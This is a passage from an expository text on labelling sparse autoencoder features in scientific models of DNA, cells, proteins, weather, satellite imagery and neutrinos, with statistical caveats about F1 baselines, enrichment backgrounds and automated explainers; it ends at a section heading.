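Brixi and colleagues did search for narrow concepts. They found features for coding regions and introns, one for the first bases of an exon after an intron, and one for the last base of an exon before an intron. In the bacterium *E. coli*, they found features for genes, for the gaps between genes, and for tRNA and ribosomal RNA, which help build proteins. Other features are active on DNA that encodes the helices and sheets in proteins, although the model's training data included no proteins. The feature for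 coding regions is active in both human and bacterial genes.

The exon and intron features also successfully mapped the genes of the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data. This shows that the names apply to a new genome, but mammoth genes closely resemble those of living mammals, so it doesn't show whether the names apply to a very different one.

Researchers can also run a contrastive search without a database by making the two groups themselves. Brixi and colleagues introduced mutations into thousands of human coding sequences and compared feature activations across mutation types. One feature in a dictionary trained only on eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) responded most to mutations that shift the three-letter reading frame or stop the protein early. These mutations do far more damage than most single-letter changes.

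Their best-known example also shows how a database match can give too narrow a name. Feature 19746 is active on prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's DNA. It is also active in CRISPR arrays, where bacteria keep short pieces of viral DNA called spacers between repeated sequences. The feature stayed active when Brixi and colleagues replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses rather than just memorising viral sequences. But a scrambled spacer contains no viral DNA, so in these arrays the feature is probably responding to the repeats around the spacer. "Prophage" describes most of what could be tested against the database, but a full name would also have to mention CRISPR arrays.

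### Judging the scores for DNA

Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays features that match known concepts in 100 bacterial genomes, many with very high F1 scores. How impressive a score is depends on how much of the genome the concept covers. About 88% of the *E. coli* genome codes for proteins, so a feature that was active at every position would detect coding regions with a precision of 0.88, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.94. For tRNA genes, which cover well under 1% of the genome, the same feature would score almost zero. An F1 of 0.9 is therefore a meaningful finding for a tRNA feature, but for a coding feature it is lower than the score of the always-active feature. Reports of F1 scores for DNA features should include this baseline.

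Human DNA is a harder test, since coding sequence makes up less than 2% of it. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compared Evo 2's features with raw activity on a human benchmark. The features won 42 of 55 tests, and their advantage was clearest in the intermediate layers. Brixi and colleagues used dictionaries from a single layer, chosen after a preliminary comparison, so a concept that seems to have no feature in that layer might have one in another. Because features didn't win the other 13 tests, raw activity is still worth trying when the aim is to detect a concept as well as possible.

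Matching works less well for the DNA that controls when genes are active. *Hidden State Genomics* correlates features from all 24 layers of another DNA model, Nucleotide Transformer, with reference maps of regulatory DNA. The matches were inconsistent from layer to layer and too weak to support causal claims. This is likely because the same regulatory sequence can be active in a liver cell and silent in a neuron. The model receives only the DNA, so labels that depend on cell type are harder to match to its features than exon boundaries, which are much the same in every cell.

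### Matching lists of genes

Geneformer and scGPT are models of single cells, each trained on at least 30 million cells. Their input lists genes and how active each one is in a cell, so a feature responds to particular genes in particular cells. The databases used to name these features list genes that belong together, for example because they all help a cell divide, rather than marking positions as protein databases do. To match a feature with one of these lists, researchers make a list of genes for the feature and test whether the two lists overlap more than chance would predict, which biologists call gene-set enrichment.

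In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) took the 20 genes with the highest average activation for each feature and compared them with five databases, which cover biological processes, pathways, interacting proteins, and regulators with their target genes. Kendiukhov tested the overlap with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that 20 genes drawn at random from a background set would overlap at least as much as the observed genes did.

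The choice of background can decide the result. Suppose 5 of a feature's 20 genes are on a list called "translation", which holds genes for building proteins, and that the list includes 200 of the human genome's about 20,000 protein-coding genes. The cells in the experiment use only 2,000 genes, but 150 of those are on the list because every cell has to build proteins.

| Background | Genes in background | Genes on the list | Expected overlap | Actual overlap | Probability by chance |
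|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 20,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.0000013 |
| Genes in these cells | 2,000 | 150 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.014 |

The feature and its genes are the same in both rows, but the p-values differ by a factor of about 10,000. The smaller background is the right one here because a gene that never appears in the cells could not have reached the top 20. With the whole genome as background, the test mostly detects that the genes came from living cells, and many features will seem to be about translation.

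Researchers test each feature against many lists, so they also have to correct for the number of tests. Kendiukhov used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false matches among those accepted, in this case to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 1,000 lists, it compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 0.00005, the next with 0.0001, and so on. It then finds the last p-value that is under its limit and accepts that one and all the smaller ones. The example's p-value of 0.0000013 passes easily, but 0.014 would pass only if about 280 of the 1,000 lists did at least that well. So this feature gets a name with the whole-genome background but almost certainly not with the correct one.

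By this method, 43,241 of Geneformer's 82,525 working features (52.4%) matched at least one list, compared with 7,595 of scGPT's 24,527 (31.0%). Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT's share may be lower because the model receives the exact activity of each gene, while Geneformer receives only a ranking, and exact values may spread information more evenly across features. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the cells, because Geneformer's features came from K562, a single line of leukaemia cells, and scGPT's came from a mixture of immune, kidney and lung cells.

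Geneformer's share also varied by layer. It was 58.6% in the first layer, fell to 45.4% about halfway through, recovered to 56.2% a few layers later, and ended at 47.0%. Kendiukhov attributes the dip to the middle layers performing intermediate steps that don't correspond to any single biological process. This is plausible, but the same dip would appear if the middle-layer features stood for real processes that the databases divide up differently.

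A match of this kind is a much weaker claim than an F1 above 0.5. It can be enough for five genes out of 20 to be on the list. Averaging over cells also discards context, so a feature that responds to a gene only in stressed cells looks the same as one that responds to it everywhere. Features also usually have several possible names. Geneformer's matched features significantly match nearly eight lists each on average, and some of these lists overlap heavily.

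One of Kendiukhov's examples shows how the title of a gene list can mislead. A feature whose top genes include ARL6IP4, SQSTM1 and JAK1 is labelled "B cell activation", but its examples all come from K562 cells, which belong to a different branch of the blood system from B cells. JAK1 passes on signals in many types of cell, so the feature may well represent signalling in general. The match is still informative, because switching off well-annotated features mostly disturbed the model's predictions for the matching genes. But it would be safer to label the feature "overlaps with the B cell activation list" and print the genes beside it.

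### Why the labelled share varies

The figure people quote most often about a dictionary is the share of its features that have a label. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) give the most careful version of this figure for proteins in *RumiFold*. They trained a general-purpose language model to predict protein structures using input from the protein model ESMC. They then trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on the language model's internal activity and on the ESMC input, and compared both with Swiss-Prot.

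| Model | Source | Labels used | Rule for a match | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | Simon and Zou | 433 Swiss-Prot concepts | F1 above 0.5 in both halves | Under 20% |
| ESMC | Lu and colleagues | 9,276 Swiss-Prot concepts | Better than an untrained dictionary | 21.3% |
| RumiFold | Lu and colleagues | 9,276 Swiss-Prot concepts | Better than an untrained dictionary | 13.7% |
| Geneformer | Kendiukhov | Five gene databases | At least one significant list | 52.4% |
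| scGPT | Kendiukhov | Five gene databases | At least one significant list | 31.0% |

Only rows with the same labels and the same rule are comparable. Geneformer has the highest share, but it was measured under the most lenient rule, so that share doesn't show that Geneformer is the easiest of these models to understand.

Lu and colleagues labeled a feature only if it predicted a concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. The untrained dictionary applies random directions to the real model's activity, so it shows how many labels a researcher would get without learning any features. Labels went to 1.1% of its features, compared with 13.7% of the trained dictionary's. Simon and Zou instead shuffled the model's weights, which shows how many labels appear when the model itself has learned nothing. A careful study would run both controls. In satellite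 data, by contrast, Benson and colleagues found that about as many features went unmatched with random directions as with trained ones.

Longer lists of concepts produce more labels, because each added concept gives every feature another chance to match and can't remove an existing match. Lu and colleagues' 9,276 concepts and 16,384 features make about 152 million pairs. If one pair in a million passed by chance, each with a different feature, 152 features would be labeled, or 0.9% of the dictionary. This is close to the share labeled in the untrained dictionary, though random directions can also pick up some real structure. At the same rate, Simon and Zou's 4.4 million pairs would produce four or five labels by chance. So a control is only useful if it uses the same list of concepts.

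The cut-off for a match matters just as much. If Simon and Zou had required an F1 of 0.8 instead of 0.5, two of their three TonB features would have lost their label. They trained 20 dictionaries for each layer and kept the one whose features matched Swiss-Prot best. This is a sensible way to choose a dictionary, but it partly selects for a high share of labelled features, so a dictionary chosen for another reason would probably have a smaller labelled share.

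A dictionary with a higher share of labelled features can have worse coverage of some kinds of concept. The ESMC dictionary has more labelled features than RumiFold's, but most of them detect protein families. Lu and colleagues also counted how many concepts had a feature of their own. Of 69 concepts for active sites, where an enzyme does its chemistry, ESMC's dictionary had features for 7 and RumiFold's had features for 19. For binding sites, the figures were 17 and 35 out of 141. RumiFold's dictionary is therefore the better choice for finding active sites, despite its lower labelled share. Its narrow features include one for the histidines that bind ubiquinone, a molecule that carries electrons in cells, with an F1 of 0.96, and one for cysteines that form bonds with each other, with an F1 of 0.75.

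Many features have no label because no database has an entry for them. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* gives the example of short motifs, the small sequence patterns that other molecules recognise. The main collection had only about 350 of them in 2025, because identifying one requires experimenters to find several protein regions with the same function and align them to see what they share. A feature for a motif that nobody has identified yet will match no entry, however precise the feature is.

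Even when the concept is in the database, curators may not have marked every case, and any unmarked case the feature finds is scored as an error. Suppose a feature finds all 100 copies of a site in a set of proteins and nothing else, but curators have marked only 60. Its precision is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75. If they have marked only 30, its F1 is 0.46 and it loses its label, despite being perfect. Lu and colleagues therefore describe their scores as lower bounds, and Simon and Zou traced some of their features' apparent errors to labels missing from Swiss-Prot.

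Databases can also make a match look better than it is. Bulloni and colleagues describe this problem for programs that predict whether a mutation causes disease. Such predictions help classify mutations in databases, and researchers then test the programs against the same databases. Protein features have a milder version of this problem. Curators assign many Swiss-Prot domains by comparing a protein's sequence with known members of a family, and ESM-2 also learned from sequences. A match to one of these labels shows that the feature agrees with a standard sequence search, which is enough to name the feature but doesn't confirm that the protein does what the label says.

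Curated labels are also mostly yes or no, but many properties of a protein vary by degree, such as how deeply an amino acid is buried or how sharply the chain bends. A program can calculate these properties from the structure of any protein, including one that no curator has examined.

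## Describing features by measured physical quantities

In fields with numerical data, researchers can label a feature by a quantity that its activation varies with. Meteorologists have pressure, wind and temperature for every point on the globe, and a program can calculate how sharply a protein bends at every amino acid. The label is a relation, such as "strongest where the pressure is lowest", with a score for how well it holds.

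### Daily and yearly cycles

MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast on 40 years of weather records, with one snapshot every six hours, and saved its internal activity after the eighth of its 16 layers. This produced 2.39 billion vectors, one for each mesh point in each snapshot. They trained dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features on these vectors.

They first looked for regular cycles. They averaged each feature's activation over the globe to get one number per snapshot, then computed the power spectrum of that series, which gives the strength of the cycles of each length. The average spectrum across all features had peaks at half a day, a day, half a year and a year.

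The half-length cycles come from averaging over the globe. Suppose a feature responds to desert in the afternoon sun. With only one desert, its global average in a day's four snapshots might be 0, 4, 0, 0, which repeats once a day. With a second desert on the other side of the planet, it would be 0, 4, 0, 4, which repeats every 12 hours. Similarly, a feature active in each hemisphere's winter has a half-yearly cycle. Averaging can also hide a cycle. A feature that followed the sun evenly around the globe would have a constant average and no peak, although its activation at any one place would rise and fall every day.

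The spectrum shows which features are worth mapping, and the maps suggest names. Among the strongly daily features, number 342 is active in very dry regions in the early morning, and number 3103 is active over ocean basins at the same time of day. Number 356 is active over rainforests during local daylight hours, mainly in the Amazon but also in Africa and Indonesia. Number 655, a yearly feature, tracks the seasonal shift in desert heating.

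A peak in the spectrum is not evidence that GraphCast has learned anything, because the weather itself has daily and yearly cycles. MacMillan and Ouellette found the same peaks when they trained a dictionary on a GraphCast with random weights. The maps differed more. The strongest features of the untrained network mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those of the trained one looked much more like weather, though this was a comparison by eye. (A few features of the trained network follow GraphCast's own mesh instead.)

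Among the yearly features, the activation of feature 1710 rises and falls with the extent of Arctic sea ice, and that of feature 1437 with the extent of Antarctic sea ice, even though GraphCast neither receives nor predicts ice extent. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other variables because ice affects the weather, but they note that they have shown only a correlation.

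That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything with a yearly cycle and the right timing will track sea ice closely. A stricter test would subtract the usual value for the time of year from both series and compare what remains. For example, Arctic ice shrank far below its normal extent in September 2012, so a feature that tracks ice, and not just the season, should also have had an unusual value that month. Without such a test, "yearly cycle that matches Arctic ice extent" is a safer label than "Arctic sea ice".

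### Looking for a cyclone feature

To find features for particular kinds of weather, MacMillan and Ouellette used a dataset in which people had outlined tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) and blocking events (high-pressure systems that stall). They transferred the outlines for 2019 to 2021 to GraphCast's mesh and fitted a separate logistic probe to each feature:

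probability of a cyclone = σ(a × activation + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and training determines the values of a and b. Because the probe's only input is a single activation, it can do little more than set a cut-off, so a good score is due to the feature rather than to a powerful classifier.

Only about one mesh point in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone, so a probe trained only for accuracy could score almost perfectly by always predicting "no cyclone". MacMillan and Ouellette therefore gave the cyclone points half of the total training weight and the other points the other half.

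The best feature, with an F1 of 0.48, was number 3243 in a dictionary of 4,096 features with 32 active at each mesh point. It followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis in 2019. The best single neuron had an F1 of 0.01, which the paper describes as essentially random. But only one point in 10,000 belongs to a cyclone, so a detector that fired at random could reach an F1 of only about 0.0002. A neuron that flagged 90% of the cyclone points and 2% of the others would score about 0.01, because it would raise about 220 false alarms for each correct one. The best neuron may well respond to something that accompanies cyclones, but its F1 is too low to justify naming it after them.

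The advantage of dictionary features over neurons depends on the kind of weather. For atmospheric rivers, the best neuron had an F1 of 0.30, slightly lower than the best feature of every dictionary but one. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that this is because atmospheric rivers correlate strongly with the amount of water vapour in the air. They also compared the activation of one river feature with two quantities, total moisture and moisture transport. The feature was strongly active where the air was transporting a lot of moisture, which is how meteorologists usually recognise these rivers, and did not simply follow total moisture.

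No feature in any dictionary scored above 0.1 for blocking. Meteorologists identify blocking partly by how long it lasts, but GraphCast's input is only two snapshots six hours apart, so the model may have no direct way to represent it.

Scoring a feature against three years of storms gives much better evidence than matching it to one storm. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) ranked the features of another weather model, SONNY, by how concentrated their activation was on the map. One feature peaked over the western Pacific on 14 September 2018, within 3 degrees of the centre of Typhoon Mangkhut, and another over western Europe on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record heatwave. Cheon calls them typhoon and heatwave detectors, but one storm isn't enough to tell whether the first feature responds to typhoons or to the western Pacific in September.

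### Position, intensity and structure

A cyclone has many measurable properties, but an F1 score against its outline tests only how well a feature matches its location. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, scored GraphCast's features on three properties separately. They used all 205 cyclones with suitable records from 2018 and 2019, at 2,115 time steps. The last column gives the median scores of feature 613, which best matched cyclone position in their main layer-8 dictionary.

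| Property | Measured in the storm | Measured in the feature | Score | Feature 613 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Mesh points within the radius of gale-force wind | Mesh points with any activation | F1 | 0.512 |
| Intensity | Largest drop in pressure below the seasonal normal | Highest activation inside the storm | Difference D, after rescaling both to 0–1 | +0.180 |
| Pressure structure | Map of the pressure drop around the centre | Map of activation in the same area | Rank correlation | 0.644 |

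The rank correlation is 1 if the activation is highest where the pressure has dropped most, second highest where it has dropped second most, and so on. For intensity, suppose the pressure drops range from 0 to 80 hectopascals and a feature's highest activations from 0 to 20. A storm with a drop of 40 then has a rescaled intensity of 0.5. If the feature reaches 14 in that storm, its rescaled activation is 0.7, so D is +0.2.

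The intensity score is the weakest of the three because D is a difference, not a correlation. A feature that responded about equally to almost every storm could have a D near zero if its usual level happened to match the intensity of a typical storm, even though it would not distinguish strong storms from weak ones.

Medians also don't show how much a feature's match to a storm changes over the storm's life. Feature 613 was weak and covered only part of Hurricane Dorian while the storm was forming in August 2019. By the evening of 1 September, when the storm was near its peak, the F1 was 0.846 and the rank correlation 0.794. The activation then faded while the cyclone was still there. "Well-organised cyclone" would fit this behaviour better than "cyclone".

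Other features respond to cyclones too. The next three had median position F1s of 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154. One of them, like feature 613, was strongest where the pressure was lowest, but the other two had negative correlations with the pressure drop, so they may respond to the outer parts of storms. To summarise how widely a property is spread over features, Liu and colleagues divide each feature's score by the total, which gives its share p, and calculate an effective number of features:

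N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

If one feature has the whole total, N is 1, and if ten features share it equally, N is 10. The four leading position features have shares of 0.485, 0.192, 0.176 and 0.146, so N is about 3.1, even though the first feature's share is two and a half times the second's.

Over the whole dictionary, N was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and 703 for intensity. The score is so lenient that the last figure doesn't mean GraphCast has 703 features for storm strength. The overlap between position and structure was much more concentrated, with an effective number of 4.4. Some of the features that best locate a cyclone therefore also trace its shape, and the two properties are neither confined to a single feature nor split between two separate groups.

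### Retraining the dictionary

All of these figures come from one dictionary, and training starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same data can produce different features. Liu and colleagues trained five dictionaries for layer 8 that differed only in their random start. The leading feature's position F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and feature 613 came from the dictionary with the highest score. The gap between the best and second-best features ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. Where the gap was 0.027, the two features were almost equally good, and calling either of them "the cyclone feature" would be arbitrary. In one dictionary, different features best matched the storms' position and their structure.

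Feature numbers don't mean the same thing across studies either. Feature 1710 tracks Arctic sea ice in MacMillan and Ouellette's work, but in Liu and colleagues' main dictionary it is the second-best match for cyclones.

The broader pattern did recur in all five dictionaries, with several features sharing each property and a smaller group combining position and structure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation: features that change from one training run to the next still tend to lie in the same small region of the activity space. Two dictionaries may therefore represent a cyclone within the same region, using features that point in different directions.

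Liu and colleagues also trained five dictionaries for each of the other 15 layers. In each dictionary, they took the feature that best matched the cyclones' current position and compared the same activations with the cyclones' position six hours later, the time GraphCast is predicting. Up to layer 7, the features fitted the current position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 onwards, they fitted the later one better. The fit to pressure structure made the same shift one layer later. Choosing features by their match to the current position biased the comparison towards the present, so the shift is probably real.

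The shift is too small to see on a map, though, because a cyclone moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers only 120 kilometres in six hours, about the distance between neighbouring mesh points. The shift also fits the results of *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and Selz, 2026), which converted the activity of GraphCast's intermediate layers back into weather maps and found that the model builds up its forecast gradually, from coarse patterns to fine ones.

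The name "the cyclone feature" is therefore too simple. Several features respond to cyclones, the leading one misses much of a storm's early and late life, another training run may split cyclones among features differently, and in deep layers the best match is with a storm's future position. MacMillan and Ouellette made forecast hurricanes stronger and weaker by changing feature 3243, so a single feature can affect the forecast, but that doesn't make it the model's only representation of a cyclone.

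### The shape of a protein

Protein databases often label a whole domain even when a feature responds to only a small part of it. Setlur and colleagues tried to describe the smaller part by its shape. They took each protein's structure from AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, and reduced it to one point per amino acid. For each amino acid, they calculated 44 numbers from a window of 21 amino acids around it. These numbers describe how sharply the chain bends, how it twists, how flat it is, how many other parts of the protein are close by, and roughly which amino acids are present.

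To measure bending, for example, the program finds the chain's direction at each point from the points on either side. The curvature is the sine of the angle between that direction and the direction at the previous point, so it is 0 on a straight stretch and 1 at a right angle.

For each feature, Setlur and colleagues then trained a classifier made of 80 small decision trees to predict from the 44 numbers where the feature would be strongly active. They compared it with four other predictors: an amino acid's position in the chain, short sequence motifs, labels for the whole protein from InterPro (a collection of protein family and domain databases), and InterPro labels for the exact amino acid. To test whether a prediction was better than chance, they shuffled the active positions within each protein 100 times. The table shows the percentage of the 10,240 features in each layer for which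 each method passed this test. The bottom row, calculated from their results, counts only features that geometry also predicted reasonably well on new proteins.

| Method | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterPro, whole protein | 56.1 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
| InterPro, exact amino acid | 42.0 | 61.5 | 67.7 |
| Position in the chain | 62.2 | 79.2 | 71.4 |
| Sequence motif | 69.3 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
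| Backbone geometry | 84.4 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Any of these | 86.5 | 93.5 | 94.6 |
| Geometry, with a score above 0.3 | 4.1 | 17.0 | 7.7 |

In layer 4, coverage falls from 92.8% to 17.0% between the fifth row and the last, because a statistically significant result can still be a very poor prediction. The score in the last row is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. A typical feature is active on 1% of amino acids, so guessing scores about 0.01. A classifier that scored 0.03 would be three times as good as guessing, and over thousands of amino acids that difference would easily be significant. But most of the positions it flagged would be wrong, and a name taken from it would be nearly useless. Setlur and colleagues also make this point and focus on the features that score above 0.3.

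The test is also too coarse to detect low coverage. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. After the correction for testing 10,240 features, a feature with that p-value counts as significant only if at least a fifth of all the features have it, so a method that explained 5% of the features would appear to explain none.

Where geometry does predict well, it can distinguish features that share a database label. Four features in layer 4 have the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", and all four have scores above 0.65. On one protein, the first is active at both ends of a helix-rich region, the second in the middle of that region, the third on the links to the next helix-rich region, and the fourth in that next region.

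Layer 4 had 578 InterPro labels that more than one feature shared, and geometry could tell apart 77.5% of the features that shared them. Setlur and colleagues judged this by comparing how much each feature's classifier relied on each of the 44 numbers. This method can miss differences in shape, because if one feature responded to sharp bends and another to straight stretches, both classifiers would rely on curvature.

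Geometry can also describe features in proteins that have no database labels. Setlur and colleagues applied their classifiers, unchanged, to 50,000 families of microbial proteins known only from environmental DNA. In 16% of the families, shape predicted at least one layer 6 feature well. The main weakness is that AlphaFold also learned from protein sequences, so its structures are not fully independent of what ESM-2 learned. A small check with structures from laboratory experiments supported the results, but structures for the microbial proteins are less reliable.

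### Dating events from orbit

With satellite data, the date of an event can help identify a feature. In *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, Young and Keshav (2026) studied AlphaEarth and a similar model, Tessera. Both produce one summary per year for every ten-metre square of land, so a feature for fire should become active on burned land only after the fire.

For each feature and year, the researchers subtracted its average activation on unburned land from its average on burned land nearby. They kept a feature if this difference was large in the year after the fire, small in every earlier year, and had mostly faded by the third year. In the area of California's 2021 Dixie Fire, 32 of Tessera's 1,024 features met these criteria. Their average activation reproduced the burn scar well, and it also peaked in the first year after three other fires not used in the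 selection.

This procedure rules out a common mistake in naming features from maps. A feature for steep conifer forest might match the outline of a forest fire very well, but it would have matched the same outline just as well the year before the fire. Young and Keshav then tested the method on 3,940 cases of fire, logging, storm damage, landslides, new lakes and crops. Groups of features chosen using some of the cases gave the expected date for 85% of the remaining disturbances. Random groups of the same size did worse for every type of disturbance. For landslides, they gave the expected date in 37% of cases, compared with 100% for the chosen groups.

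However, the expected date can be later than the event itself. Two storms, in November 2017 and January 2018, felled similar forests in central Europe, and the features peaked in 2018 for both. For a third storm, in October 2018, the features peaked in 2019 in most of the affected areas. So the features peak in the first growing season when the damage is visible, and using the peak as the year of the storm would date the first and third storms a year late.

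The features don't record causes well either. Wildfires are mostly distinguishable from fires that land managers set on purpose, because the deliberate fires are milder. But wind, bark beetles and logging all remove trees, and the features could not be used to distinguish these causes. A feature chosen with maps of storm damage should therefore be called "sudden loss of tree cover", whatever the map is called.

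### Quantities that vary together

Measured quantities are often correlated, so a feature that tracks one will usually seem to track others. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, with a model for IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light from particles. Their best feature was active on clean events, meaning those with few signals that might be noise. It separated bright, clean events from dim, noisy ones with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

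The feature responds to both how bright and how clean an event is, so the researchers called it "bright-clean" rather than "event quality", a natural alternative. Noisy events also tend to be dim, so they tested the two properties separately. When they compared clean and noisy events that were alike in brightness, number of light pulses and direction, the score fell to 0.79. The feature also separated bright from dim events when all of them were clean, with a score of 0.82.

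Averages can make a feature look much more closely tied to brightness than it is. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues sorted events into groups by brightness, the average activation of another of their features rose steadily from group to group, with a trend score of 0.92 out of 1. But across individual events, its correlation with brightness was only 0.05, and they did not accept it as a brightness feature.

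Nearby places on a map resemble each other, so almost any regional feature correlates with climate. Benson and colleagues found an AlphaEarth feature for woody vegetation, and 80% of its strongest examples lay in tropical rainforest climates. But when they divided forests into random compact regions of the same size, these regions matched the climate and vegetation maps about as well as their features did. The feature might therefore represent a kind of forest or only a part of the world. The researchers also measured the distance over which a feature's activation stays similar, which was 20 to 33 kilometres for the median feature. This distance is useful to include in a label because a feature that changes from field to field can't represent a climate zone. However, it isn't evidence of learning, because features with random directions had a median of 23 kilometres.

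### Exact labels and short names

A measured label for Liu and colleagues' feature 613 would read roughly: "Layer 8, main dictionary. Active area overlaps the gale-force area of tropical cyclones (median F1 0.51, 2018–2019). Strongest where pressure is lowest (rank correlation 0.64). Weak in forming and dying storms." Another researcher could check every part of this label on new storms and find exactly where it fails. The name "cyclone feature" is much easier to remember and search for, but it is hard to prove wrong.

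The exact version is also incomplete, because Liu and colleagues chose position, intensity and pressure structure in advance. If feature 613 followed humidity, none of the three scores would reveal it. Numbers make a label precise only about the quantities someone chose to measure, just as a database match is limited to the concepts on its list.

Short names work well when one quantity clearly dominates. Young and Keshav found a feature in Iowa that was active almost only on maize, which made up 91% of its active pixels but only 45% of the area. When farmers switched fields from maize to soya, the feature went from being active on 82% of those fields' pixels to 5%. The name "maize" therefore leaves out very little. For most features, a better compromise is to use a short name that keeps the main complication, such as "bright-clean", and store the measurements beside it.

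The geometric labels for proteins are the hardest to shorten. Each label is a trained classifier and a list of how much the classifier relies on each of 44 measurements, and few biologists could picture a shape from that. Setlur and colleagues describe one such feature as responding to strongly twisted, compact regions rich in beta sheets, which a biologist can understand at once. But someone had to look at the structures to write that description, and each layer has 10,240 features to describe.

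## Having a language model write the description

Thousands of features are too many to describe by hand, so researchers give the evidence for each one to an automated explainer, a language model that writes a description.

For text models, the explainer usually summarizes a sample of documents in 10 to 20 tokens (word fragments), according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The same model then uses only the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models test each other's descriptions rather than their own. Some test examples are deliberately hard because the feature is inactive on them but another feature with a similar direction is active.

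### Why the sequence isn't enough

An explainer that receives 40 proteins as strings of letters has very little evidence on which to base a description. *AI for Biologists* (2026) compares learning biology from biological data to deciphering an extinct language, where the vocabulary has to be inferred and no living speaker can confirm the grammar. Language models can also be bad at spotting patterns in letters, even in ordinary text, and protein and DNA sequences contain only letters. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that an explainer described one text feature as detecting "short substrings", when it responded to tokens ending in "u". They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and larger models may do better.

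The usual remedy is to add metadata, which is what people already know about each example, such as the protein's name, family, binding sites and structure. Suppose one row of the evidence reads "Nudix hydrolase; Nudix box at positions 38–59; feature active at position 52, glutamate", and nine other rows look similar. The explainer can then propose "a conserved glutamate in the Nudix box" from the table, without having to find a pattern in the sequences.

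The choice of metadata limits what the description can be about. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude to describe features. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, they asked it to compare the features with known properties of each protein, such as its function, its family and its location in the cell. One sample description concerns proteins that carry ions or amino acids across membranes, particularly the cell's outer membrane. The features most often corresponded to protein families and to certain functions, including several metabolic processes. These are all properties of whole proteins, as are the ones MIT News lists, so the result may reflect the choice of metadata as well as what the model mostly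 represents. A feature for one sharp bend in the protein chain could easily have been named after a family in which that bend is common.

### Predicting activations from a description

Simon and Zou gave their explainer information about individual amino acids as well. They picked 1,200 features at random and made a table for each, with one row per example protein. Each row listed the protein's Swiss-Prot entry, the feature's highest activation on that protein (rounded to a tenth), and the positions and identities of the amino acids where the feature was active. The Swiss-Prot entry included free text, which their database matching could not use. From this table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that Anthropic has since replaced, wrote a detailed description and a one-sentence summary.

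Claude then received a second set of proteins with their Swiss-Prot entries but without activations, and used the description to predict the highest activation in each protein. The median correlation with the actual values was 0.72. This is encouraging, since Swiss-Prot concepts labelled fewer than 20% of the features.

A correlation of 0.72 is easier to reach on this test than it sounds. Of the 38 proteins in each test set, ten come from the top tenth of the activation scale, ten have no activation, and the rest are spread evenly in between. If every active protein sits in the middle of its tenth, a description that reveals only whether a protein activates the feature, so that Claude predicts 1 for every active protein and 0 for the rest, gives a correlation of 0.71. Under the same assumption, a description that picks out only the ten strongest proteins gives 0.75. So the typical description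 was good enough to separate extremes, but it may not have conveyed anything about what makes an activation moderate.

The test also requires only one number per protein, so a description can be wrong about where in the protein the feature activates without losing points. "Active in kinases" would probably score well for all three of Simon and Zou's kinase features, although they activate in different places. Text explainers usually have to predict the activation of each token, which is harder.

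Claude needed the metadata during the test because it could hardly have recognised a kinase from the letters alone. The score therefore depends on both the metadata and the description. One way to separate their effects is to repeat the predictions with the same metadata but a description taken from another feature. If the correlation stays high, the original description contributed little.

Simon and Zou also compared each feature's description score with how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The correlation was 0.11, so either score accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. They suggest that a language model can describe many features well whether or not they fit the database. For example, a feature for a family of sugar-attaching enzymes is mostly active in proteins whose binding sites nobody has labelled in Swiss-Prot. Claude could still describe the feature because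 the free text mentions what these enzymes do.

The weak correlation could have more mundane explanations. The database score is based on individual amino acids and the description score on whole proteins, so a feature can do well on one and badly on the other. A description score from 38 proteins is also noisy, and noise weakens any correlation. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that descriptions are independent of existing knowledge. Another example, feature 8386, suggests that they depend on it. This feature responds to a particular kind of helix built from beta strands, which has no Swiss-Prot annotation and occurs in proteins with many different functions. Claude identified the shape, but its predictions were less accurate than for features tied to a well-known function. We would expect this if you can't tell from a new protein's metadata whether it contains the shape.

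Each description needs its own test, because a feature with a good database match can still get a poor description, and a feature with no match can get a good one.

### The ESMC descriptions

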